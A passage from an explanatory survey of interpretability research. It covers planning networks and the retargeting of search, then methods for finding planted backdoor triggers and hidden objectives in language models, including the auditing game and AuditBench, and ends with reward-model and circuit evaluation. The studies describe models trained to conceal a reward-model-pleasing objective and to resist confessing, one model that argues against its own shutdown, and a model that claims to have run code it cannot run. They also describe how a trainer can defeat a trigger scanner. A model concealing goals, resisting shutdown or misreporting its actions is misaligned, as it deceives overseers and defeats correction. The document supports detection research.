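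The channels therefore don't seem to store the cost of a step. The network usually takes short paths because plans grow one square at a time, so a short path normally connects first and then suppresses the alternatives. An observer who fitted a reward to ordinary play would probably infer a penalty for each step, although the path channels contain no such number. This is an example of the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning in a real network, and only inspecting the network revealed it. However, the evidence is limited to one puzzle with an artificial starting state.

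Whether the network is a mesa-optimiser in this sense depends on whether it explicitly represents an objective. It builds, prunes and chooses between plans, but it scores a plan by the strength of the plan's own activations, which depends on how quickly and firmly a path connects. No separate part of the network ranks finished plans by a stated criterion. The network has an output that predicts future reward, but this is separate from the output that selects the next move. Taufeeque and colleagues think the reward output probably counts the active squares in the path channels. The study therefore gives good evidence that the network plans and reasonably good evidence that it represents targets, but the claim about a value is an interpretation.

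### Redirecting a search

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed using this kind of inspection to control advanced systems. If training produces a general search process that takes its target as an input, an analyst could locate the process, find where it reads the target, and write in a different one. The analyst would not need to retrain the system or specify a reward for every situation. But the proposal works only if the target is separate from the rest of the search and the network already has a concept for the target people want.

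Editing channel 55 in the maze network is a small version of this idea, since changing a single number redirected the agent to a chosen place. But the edit could only replace one location with another, it sometimes had no effect, and nobody has shown that the channel feeds a search. The Sokoban network does appear to search, but its aim isn't stored in one place that an analyst could overwrite. The kernels that start paths at targets, the kernels that extend those paths, and the competition between directions all help determine which outcome the network reaches.

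Critics of the proposal object that a trained system may have no central search to redirect, because its apparent goal could be the combined effect of many heuristics that each act only in certain situations. An edit might then change the agent's behaviour in the situations the analyst tested but not in others. The maze network fits this description fairly well. Its attraction to the cheese appears to be stronger when the cheese is visually close, it still tends to head for the corner, and editing all 11 channels missed part of the mechanism.

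A supporter could reply that a small network trained on a narrow task should be expected to learn heuristics. General search becomes more useful as situations become more varied, because a system can't store a rule for each one. The Sokoban network partly supports this reply, since it developed a planning procedure without anyone building one in. It also uses heuristics alongside planning, as its preference for straight paths comes from the relative size of two sets of weights. To redirect such a network, an analyst would have to change both the targets from which it plans and the biases that decide between its plans.

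## Recovering planted triggers and hidden objectives from language models

Nobody chose the aims of the maze and Sokoban networks, so the researchers had no known answer to check their analysis against. Researchers who study language models often create a known answer by training a secret trigger or objective into a model, which they or others then try to recover.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

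A backdoor consists of a trigger and the behaviour it switches on. Researchers usually find a trigger by running the model on many inputs until one makes it misbehave. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, instead looked for triggers in the weights, without running the suspect model.

Khilar fine-tuned small public language models, training them further on a narrower set of examples, to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even if the user suggested a wrong answer. In one model, an eighth of the training prompts began with "Quartz ledger:", and the training answers to these agreed with whatever the user had suggested. The model got about 88% of ordinary questions right, but it endorsed the user's mistake almost every time the phrase appeared. Other training prompts began with decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:"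 but had correct answers, so a method that only detected unusual openings would often have returned a decoy.

The analyst needs the suspect's weights, the base model it came from, and about half a dozen clean fine-tunes of the same base. Subtracting a clean model's weights from the suspect's gives a table of changes, ΔW, for each weight matrix. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the main model in these tests has a vocabulary of 49,152. For every token k, Khilar measures how strongly the changes act on it:

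σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_k‖.

Here x_k is the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches the layer, and the average is over the matrices that take x_k as input. To find x_k, the analyst runs the trusted base model on every token, placing each one after a few neutral openings such as "In the year". A simpler version used the token's original embedding at every layer. In 12 tests, most of them on models whose earliest layers held little of the signal, the simpler version found the right word 8 times and the full version found it all 12 times.

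The raw score σ says little about the trigger, because every fine-tune of a given base model tends to amplify the same directions. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores across pairs of clean models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) is the average over those pairs and s(k) the standard deviation. Suppose one token scores 9 in the suspect, while the clean pairs average 8.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Its z is only 0.5. Another token scores 3, but the clean pairs average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its z is 10 and it is the one to investigate. On three designs that Khilar scored both ways, σ found no triggers and z found all three.

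The method does this for the attention and MLP parts of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and keeps each token's highest z. It then reports the top token that consists of at least three letters. For "Quartz ledger:", it reported "ledger".

Khilar wrote the procedure down before testing it on new triggers. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. A random guess would be right about one time in ten thousand, so luck can't explain this. But the 14 models contain only six different trigger phrases, with several models trained on each phrase from different random starting points, and Khilar had already used two of the six while working out which layers to read. The method also succeeded on all six backdoors in a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Khilar doesn't count these because the model's clean versions answered only 57% of questions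 correctly.

### Which weights to read

Choosing which layers to read by how much fine-tuning changed them lets whoever trained the model decide where the analyst looks, because that person controls the size of the changes. Khilar tried three rules of this kind. Two failed and the third passed by a small margin. One of the rules failed even without an adversary. It skipped any layer that had changed less than in clean models, so it skipped every layer when the suspect model was trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate.

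The rule that Khilar kept reads the same early layers in every model and drops a layer only if it hasn't changed at all. Someone who knows the statistic can still train a model to defeat this rule without weakening the backdoor. In all eight models that Khilar trained this way, the trigger ranked first in at least one layer, but another token ranked first when the method took the maximum over layers. Reporting the top token from each layer would recover these triggers, but it would also produce about ten candidates per model and an unknown number of false alarms.

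The recovered token is evidence of what fine-tuning marked in the weights, but those marks are not the backdoor's mechanism. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The scan also recovered the trigger from one model whose backdoor no longer worked. An analyst can still use the token without understanding the mechanism. Deleting it from the prompt reduced the backdoor's average success rate across six models from 100% to 5%.

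These results come from one artificial task and models of at most half a billion parameters. Khilar cites a cruder method that only labels fine-tuned models as clean or backdoored. Its score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, and guessing would score 0.5. Cryptographers have built backdoors that no efficient analysis can detect, though they set the weights directly instead of planting the behaviour through training examples.

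### Sparse autoencoders

If the trigger is known, the analyst can run the model and study how its activations respond. Single neurons are often a poor unit for this, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that rewrites an activation in terms of features that are easier to interpret. It turns the activation x into a much longer list of non-negative numbers h₁, h₂, … and then rebuilds x from them:

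x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction that the SAE learns. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping nearly all the h's at zero, so a few features account for each activation. The analyst interprets a feature by reading the passages on which its h is largest, ablates it by leaving its term out of the sum, and steers with it by adding extra d to the activation.

The features depend partly on the SAE. The scale of h is arbitrary, as is the scale of a ReLU neuron's weights, and a second SAE trained on the same model may decompose the activations into different features.

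### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

Gaperon is a family of French and English language models whose developers planted harmless triggers in the training data. Three Latin words, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", make the models continue an English text in French. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced how the 8-billion-parameter version does this. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last position of the text. The signal stays there through the middle layers, and the MLP in the last of the 32 layers does most of the conversion into French words.

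Five of the six possible orders of the words also switched the language at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal did so 70% of the time. The network therefore responds to variations of the phrase its developers planted, and an analyst shouldn't expect to recover one exact string. Khilar makes a similar point and calls the recovered token "trigger-equivalent".

Through much of the middle of the network, probes that distinguish French from English classified the triggered text as English. But corrupting the last position at any of those layers stopped the switch, so the signal was present in a form the probes couldn't detect. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that it lies at right angles to the model's ordinary French direction. They concede that the French direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is best hidden, and base their argument on the interventions.

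*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) then trained SAEs on Gaperon and looked for features that respond to the trigger. It compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and random training text. A feature that also fires on the translation requests may represent French rather than the trigger. Each feature was scored by F1, which is 1 if the feature fires on every triggered prompt and on nothing else.

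They then tested whether the features control the language. They ablated them on triggered prompts, counting a test only if the model still switched at least half the time when the SAE's full reconstruction replaced the activation. They also steered with single features on prompts that contained no trigger. These are the best results for four groups of SAEs at layer 15, where the F1, steering and ablation figures in a row may come from different SAEs:

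| Target language | Type of SAE and training text | Best F1 | Prompts switched by steering | Fall in switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | JumpReLU, extra triggers | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points |
| French | Matryoshka, extra triggers | 1.000 | 2% | 6 points |
| French | JumpReLU, ordinary mix | 0.946 | 95% | 38 points |
| German | JumpReLU, ordinary mix | 0.946 | 7% | 2 points |

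The first two rows have perfect detectors for the same trigger in the same layer, but only the first group is useful for control. The last two rows have equal F1 scores but very different effects, perhaps because German made up less than 1% of the models' training data. Features from the outputs of attention and MLP blocks were also good detectors but rarely changed the language. The features that did change it came from the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output.

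A feature with a high F1 is therefore enough to flag suspicious inputs, but not necessarily to remove the backdoor. In both Gaperon studies, the researchers already knew the trigger, so the results explain how a planted constant acts in the network but don't show that an SAE would find an unknown one.

### The auditing game

An objective is harder to recover than a trigger because it has no short string to match. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test in which one group at the company trained a model with a secret objective and four other teams tried to discover it.

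The objective concerned reward models. Developers commonly train a reward model to imitate human judgements of answers, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A language model with information about the reward model's mistakes could exploit them. Anthropic invented 52 such mistakes, or biases. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish.

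Anthropic first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on model-written documents to teach it that reward models have these 52 biases, then trained it to exploit 47 of them in its answers. In parallel, Anthropic trained it never to admit why it behaved this way, since it otherwise readily admitted the reason.

As a test, the model was never trained to exploit the other five biases, though it had read about them. It exploited them anyway. Learning 47 separate habits can't explain this, because the 52 behaviours have nothing in common except the claim that reward models like them. Anthropic concludes that the model's objective is to please reward models. In the terms used earlier for agents, this is good evidence of what the model's answers select for, but it isn't evidence of an internal search. Other objectives would also always fit the same behaviour equally well. And because the biases are fictional,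 the model was pursuing what its documents said about reward models, not the scores a real one would give.

The auditing teams knew nothing about the training. They had different levels of access to the model, and three also received a representative sample of its training data. After an open investigation, Anthropic showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and for everything else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer had to mention exploiting reward-model errors and list the biases.

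Of the four teams, only the three with the training data succeeded. They found the small part of the data that describes the biases, then either read the list there or asked the model for it. They got to that data in several ways. Some catalogued odd answers, such as a sushi recipe with chocolate. Others wrote the opening of the model's reply as if it came from a hidden scratchpad, and the model sometimes continued by mentioning that it should avoid discussing reward models.

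The fastest team used an SAE, and one researcher found the crucial training data in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the active features, and found one that responded to descriptions of reward-model biases. Anthropic then used the same sentence as a query in an ordinary search engine that ranks training documents by similarity of meaning and found the same documents equally well, so the SAE had no advantage over search in this case.

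The two methods give different results when the analyst starts with a chocolate omelette recipe. Searching the training data returns more recipes. But some of the SAE features active while the model writes the recipe are about reward-model biases, and switching these features on and off showed that they helped cause the chocolate to appear. The SAE therefore let the analyst link the behaviour to a cause that shares no words with it.

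Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and one model. The result depended heavily on the training data, and in practice there may be no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with a model.

### A public copy of the model

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. They used the same documents, but taught the model to exploit the biases by showing it pairs of better and worse answers. Like the original, this model exploited the five biases they had held out. A version trained only on good answers exploited them less, so the training method affects how far a planted objective generalises.

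The objective was harder to extract from the copy than from the original model. Anthropic's researchers had obtained information about the original's biases in 1.2% of attempts by making it write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% by making it complete a third-person description of itself. Both techniques almost never worked on the copy.

The researchers then applied an existing SAE that had not been trained on the documents about biases. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the model's answers, one fires when the model exploits a bias, for instance by adding an unneeded decimal point or recommending a film. It also fires on the documents that describe the biases. This suggests that the model handles these unrelated behaviours partly through a common representation. However, the evidence concerns only when the feature is active, and Gaperon shows that activity can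 be weak evidence of control. In the original Llama model, the feature responds to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who didn't already know the secret might have passed over it. Sheshadri and colleagues ran no auditing game and don't claim that the feature would have helped in one.

### AuditBench

A test with one model and four human teams can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models and replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that can repeat the investigation as often as needed. Each model is again based on Llama 3.3 70B and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

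The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either good, unrevealing answers alone or those answers together with penalties for confessing. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two planting methods and the two methods of training against confession gives the 56 models.

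The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the behaviour, and another model judged whether any guess was right. The score is therefore generous, because nine wrong guesses cost nothing. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools:

| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
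| Chat, plus raw text completion with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus making the model write the user's messages, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus writing the start of the model's answers, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus the same three techniques with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. They succeeded because a second AI model supplied many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques were no better than chat.

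Tools that read or change activations helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by three or four points on models that had been penalised for confessing during training. SAEs gave little benefit overall, with some exceptions. For one model that expresses scepticism about AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed to regulation as a topic. However, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts with automatic text completion.

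The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had seen only good answers in the second stage, but 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from demonstrations, with confessions penalised. On the latter models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. An auditing tool tested only on the first kind of model would look much better than it is. The model in the original auditing game had also learned from documents.

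Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigating agent often failed to reach the right answer even when it had useful evidence. For a model that hard-codes the answers to programming tests, the SAE showed features about competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. When the steering tool caused a model to generate false admissions of faults, the agent investigated those faults. Some of these failures are probably due to the agent rather than the tools, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the same SAE output.

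### Testing for a suspected behaviour by fine-tuning

If no prompt reveals a behaviour, its presence may still affect how easily the model learns. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a behaviour they suspect, but let only a small random share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need little change to show it everywhere. The measure is

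R = (score after training a fraction of the weights) / (score after training all of them),

where the score is another model's rating of how strongly the answers show the behaviour. Dividing in this way allows for the fact that some behaviours are harder to learn than others. The fraction has to be neither too small, when nothing is learned, nor too large, when every model learns.

The researchers first trained five models that misbehave only if the prompt indicates that nobody will review the answers. For example, one ignores dangers the user mentions, and another argues against its own shutdown. Ten kinds of attack failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved controls, but fine-tuning 5% of the weights separated all five from their controls. When the researchers tried every behaviour on every model, four of the five models took up their own hidden behaviour far more readily than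 the others.

They next tested smaller versions of the AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B. They had registered a screening rule in advance: a model qualified only if it showed its behaviour on more than 50% of prompts designed to trigger it, and if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the gap between its rate and the unmodified Qwen model's was above 20 percentage points. Seven of 13 models passed, and the method distinguished all seven from the unmodified model, even though the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. For the model sceptical of AI laws, the examples involved dismissing internal safety reviews and urging rapid deployment.

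Registering the rule prevented the researchers from dropping models on which the method failed, but the rule also limits the success rate of seven out of seven to strong behaviours. The six excluded models include the one with the subtle loyalty to Russia, and an auditor is most likely to miss behaviours like that. The only comparison here was with a model that had no hidden behaviour, so some of the difference could arise because fine-tuned models learn odd behaviour more readily in general. The experiment with five models makes this less likely, because each model in it mostly responded to its own behaviour.

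Kane and colleagues also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma3-27b-it sometimes expresses distress after several turns of conversation, and it learned this behaviour from a smaller share of the weights than two comparable models needed. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs. The Qwen comparison is hard to interpret because developers train models not to insult people or recommend drugs, and that training alone could slow the learning. The Gemma result avoids this problem because its control behaviours were answering in Greek and mentioning birds.

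This method gives a yes-or-no answer about a behaviour the auditor has already thought of. It doesn't recover the trigger or reveal why the behaviour exists, and Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the answer is wrong.

### Taking a reward model's score apart

Reward models are easier to inspect than the language models trained on them, because their output is a single number. A reward model is usually a language model in which one weighted sum replaces the step that predicts the next word. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes software that uses this. If h is the model's final activation, its score is

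r = w·h + b.

The score depends only on how far the activation vector h extends along the direction of the weights w. Apart from a final rescaling, h is the sum of what each attention and MLP block has added to the residual stream, so the score is also a sum, with one term w·c for each block's contribution c. If w is (2, −1), a block that adds (1, 0) contributes 2 to the score and a block that adds (0.5, 2) contributes −1. SAE features can be ranked the same way, by the dot product of w with each feature's direction d.

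Only differences between scores have a fixed meaning, because reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, and subtracting one score from the other cancels b.

Nadaf applied the method to two public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. In Skywork, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for 199 of 200 pairs of answers that differed in helpfulness. But large contributors didn't necessarily have large causal effects, which Nadaf measured by swapping each block's activations between the preferred and rejected answers in a pair. For helpfulness, the largest contributions came from the last three MLPs (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), while the largest effects came from swaps in the first two MLPs and the first attention block (30.31, 11.53 and 6.09). Averaged over three pairs, the rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM.

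A mismatch is expected, because an early block can add little to the final sum directly but still change what every later block does. Three pairs per model are too few to establish how large it is. The swaps are also an imperfect standard, because one had an effect of 30.31, nearly five times the average difference of 6.4 between two answers' scores. That swap may have disrupted the model generally instead of removing a preference.

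Nadaf also found a direction for each of six concepts, including agreement and verbosity, measured its alignment with w, and added it to Skywork's activations to see how the score changed. For every concept, the score rose linearly at a rate between 2.8 and 3 times the alignment. The formula r = w·h + b alone would produce this pattern if the direction were added just before the final sum, so the test may reveal little about how the rest of the network processes the concept. The software's built-in bias checks provide even weaker evidence. Their finding that Skywork penalises confident wording and ArmoRM rewards it is based on two pairs of answers.

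None of these experiments tests Nadaf's claim that a language model trained on a reward model with the wrong preferences inherits them exactly, and there are reasons to doubt it. A trained model's objective can differ from its training signal, and the model in the auditing game pursued preferences that no reward model had. A language model can also fail to learn a preference that its reward model has, because training can't reinforce an answer that the language model never produces. Developers can therefore inspect a reward model to learn which faults to look for in the language model. Nadaf acknowledges that it is an open question whether removing a preference from the reward model also removes it from the language model trained on it.

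### Whether planted objectives are easier to find

Nearly all the successes with language models involve secrets that researchers planted, and these may be unusually easy to recover. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this concern about their own AuditBench models, citing Minder and colleagues' finding that narrow fine-tuning alters a small and readable part of a model's representations. An objective that grew out of ordinary training might be spread much more widely.

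The methods also depend on conditions created by planting the behaviour. Khilar's statistic needs clean fine-tunes of the same base model for comparison, but when a behaviour emerged during the original training, no clean version exists. The teams in the auditing game won by finding documents that explicitly state the secret. On AuditBench, models that had learned from such documents were the easiest to audit.

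However, researchers trained many of these models to resist discovery, which can make planted behaviors hard to find. The success rate on the most resistant AuditBench models was 22.2%. Unplanned quirks have usually had no such training. The fabricated code runs in Qwen and the distress in Gemma were found without any planted ground truth, although other researchers had found both before Kane and colleagues tested for them.

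The objection is strongest against methods that read weights or search training data, and weaker against those that only question the model. No method's success rate on planted behaviours can be assumed to hold for unplanned ones, but the rate is still useful for rejecting tools. A tool that can't find a planted behaviour under these favourable conditions is unlikely to find an unplanned one.

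## Testing whether a recovered constant or objective is right

The researchers who built AuditBench knew what each model was hiding, so they could mark every guess right or wrong. Nobody has the answer for an ordinary trained network, and an analyst who has recovered a constant or an objective from one needs other ways to check it. These five tests run from weakest to strongest:

| Test | What a pass rules out | How it can mislead |
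|---|---|---|
| The explanation predicts outputs on new inputs | A description that fits only the recorded data | Another mechanism may give the same outputs |
| Removing the value breaks the behaviour | A value that the network stores but never uses | Removal may damage something else, or a backup may hide the damage |
| Changing the value changes the behaviour by the predicted amount | A part that matters for some other reason | The prediction may fail for larger changes |
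| A hand-built replacement does the task | An explanation with missing steps | The replacement may use a different method |
| The network's accuracy follows from the explanation | An explanation that ignores the causes of errors | One estimate may be close by luck |

Prediction is the weakest test. The imitation networks that Beiser and colleagues trained on handwritten digits passed it even though most of their weights were wrong. A value can look unimportant when it is removed if other values compensate for it, as with the six frequencies in Rangamani's recurrent network.

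Predicting the size of an edit's effect is a stronger test than predicting that there will be some effect, because the size is harder to get right by luck. In a linear attention layer that takes one gradient step, doubling the number believed to be the step size should double every prediction. If the predictions only became less accurate, the analyst would know that the number matters, but not that it is a step size. For an objective, the equivalent test is to write in a new target and check that the system pursues it. This worked only some of the time in the maze network.

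An analyst who builds a replacement by hand has to specify every step. The replacement is most convincing if it also reproduces the network's mistakes, as Alex's modified MD5 did for long texts. Deducing the network's accuracy is even harder, because the analyst has to work out how often it fails.

### Checking the tests on known circuits

Researchers can check a test by applying it to a network whose workings they already know. Tracr (Lindner and colleagues, 2023) compiles a program into a transformer, so researchers can compare the test's result with the program. Like the Jane Street network, a compiled network is a favourable case, and a method that works on it may still fail on trained weights. InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) supplies small, partly synthetic models along with the circuit each one uses.

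In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues examined the standard test for circuits, using ten InterpBench models and four tasks in pretrained language models for which other researchers had published circuits. The test keeps the circuit but replaces the signals it receives from the rest of the network with activations from another prompt (resampling), averages over many prompts, or zeros. The closer the circuit's output probabilities are to those of the intact network, the higher its faithfulness score.

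Geng and colleagues tested whether a higher faithfulness score means a better circuit. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size, measuring how often each gave the same answer as the intact network on 100 new prompts. For one task, which asks for a later year, they counted correct answers instead. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher score did worse on these prompts.

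The first test used circuits made by replacing between one component and 75% of the components in a known circuit with others. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the circuit pairs in the language-model tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% in InterpBench. No search algorithm had chosen these circuits, so the errors came from the scoring.

They then ran four automated methods that search for circuits. These are the results for the language-model tasks, with the average loss in performance on misranked pairs, in percentage points, in brackets:

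| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The losses in the resampling column average only one or two points, so most of these pairs were nearly equal, and with 100 prompts some of the reversals could be noise. The two measures can also disagree without either being wrong, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. Faithfulness compares whole probability distributions, while the test on new prompts scores only the final answer.

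Replacing signals with zeros produced much more serious errors. In one InterpBench model, the known circuit matched the intact network's answers 99.89% of the time. Yet zero replacement scored edited versions of the circuit above the original in 71.7% of comparisons, and these wrongly favoured versions did 61 points worse on average.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to context distortion, meaning that the replaced signals put the circuit in conditions that never occur in the intact network. To test this, they restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and in 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough. The search tried up to 50 random selections per pair, so luck probably accounts for some of the 96. The researchers limited this by requiring each selection to work on new prompts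 too.

Their measure of performance has a weakness because it also replaces the signals outside the circuit, by resampling. It can't identify the right circuit either. On nine of the ten InterpBench models, the circuits that EAP-IG found matched the network's answers more often, on average, than the known circuit did. Published circuits can also be unreliable standards for comparison. The one for completing Python documentation matched only 34% of the model's answers. If the true circuit is known, the analyst can avoid both problems by comparing the recovered circuit with it part by part.

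### A network whose accuracy can be deduced

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sets a stricter standard. Its *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC treats an explanation of such a network as a mechanistic estimate, a prediction of the network's accuracy deduced from its structure without running it on samples.

The best-understood example has ten parameters and two hidden neurons. It reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and reports the position of the second-largest, which with two numbers is simply the smaller. Its hidden state h starts at zero, and the network updates it after each number:

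h ← ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x).

After the network processes the second number, a third table of weights, W_oh, turns h into one logit for each position. The network's answer depends only on the sign of Δ, the logit for x₁ minus the logit for x₀. Δ should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger.

ARC first rescaled the two neurons so that their input weights were exactly +1 and −1. Each neuron's weight on its own previous value then lies between −1 and 0, and its weight on the other neuron's previous value is at least 1.

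The network has no biases, so the boundaries at which its neurons switch on or off all run through the point (0, 0). They divide the plane of possible inputs into six wedges, and in each wedge

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive constants that differ from wedge to wedge. Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the diagonal x₀ = x₁. In these, the analyst only has to check which constant is larger. For example, if both numbers are positive, x₁ is larger than x₀ and a₁ is larger than a₀, then Δ must be negative, which is correct.

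The diagonal runs through the other two wedges, one for positive numbers and one for negative numbers. Here the network is always right only if a₀ and a₁ are equal, and training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹). Suppose a₀ is 1.0005 and a₁ is 1. For the inputs 1 and 1.0002, Δ is 1.0005 − 1.0002 = 0.0003. It should be negative, so the network picks the wrong number.

The inputs that cause errors fill a thin sliver between the diagonal and the line on which a₀x₀ = a₁x₁. A difference of 1 part in 2,048 tilts this line by about 1/4,096 of a radian. There are two slivers, so together they cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π. ARC tests the network on Gaussian inputs, for which every direction from (0, 0) is equally likely, and the error rate is therefore about

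1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The deduction takes a handful of calculations, while sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to produce more than a few errors.

The analysis also shows how to build a version that makes no errors:

| Weights | First hidden neuron | Second hidden neuron |
|---|---|---|
| From the input | 1 | −1 |
| From the first neuron's previous value | −1 | 1 |
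| From the second neuron's previous value | 1 | −1 |
| To the logit for x₀ | 1 | −1 |
| To the logit for x₁ | −1 | 1 |

After the first number, the neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), and subtracting the second from the first gives x₀. After the second number, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The logits are then x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, so the larger logit always marks the smaller number. Here Δ is 2x₀ − 2x₁, and the two constants are exactly equal. Because the replacement is perfect, studying it alone could not have shown that the trained network fails once in 13,000 times.

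### Surprise accounting

A correct deduction can still explain very little, for instance if it consists of checking every possible input. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a way to measure how much an explanation leaves to coincidence:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so correctly guessing a fair coin toss counts as one bit. The explanation also adds bits whenever it relies on a fact that could easily have been different.

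ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Each pattern that an analyst notices changes the total:

| What the analyst has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR, which is TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
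| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to state and explains about as many, so by itself it saves almost none. Combined with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, it shows that one half of the circuit computes the negation of the other. The final OR combines the two halves, so its output is always true.

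For the ten-parameter network, ARC counts

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size;
- 4 bits for which constant is larger in each of the four outer wedges;
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two wedges, at 11 bits each.

The total surprise is about 40 bits, and almost nothing is left unexplained, because the error rate was calculated nearly exactly. ARC says an analyst fully understands a network when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. It considers 40 bits a plausible match, since training probably had to push the constants close together. This is a judgement, because ARC did not measure the optimisation separately.

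Checking a network wedge by wedge works only when there are few wedges. Their number grows exponentially with depth, so a wedge-by-wedge explanation of a deep network would soon contain more bits than the weights. ARC's next example is a network with 32 parameters that takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases and produced an estimate about as efficient as sampling. It also built a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate. ARC believes it more or less fully understands the 32-parameter network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one.

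### Where the explanation runs out

The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons. It reads ten numbers and finds the position of the second-largest with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what five of its neurons do, at least approximately.

Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. If n₂ and n₄ are their values before the network reads x, their new values are roughly

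n₂ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

n₄ ← ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄).

Neuron 2 thus stores the previous maximum, and neuron 4 stores the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. With the inputs 3, 1 and 5, they behave as follows:

| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum (largest so far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Neuron 7 holds this running maximum minus the latest input. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the previous input out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the input before that. These values help find the second-largest number, because leaving out one input lowers the maximum only if that input was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest.

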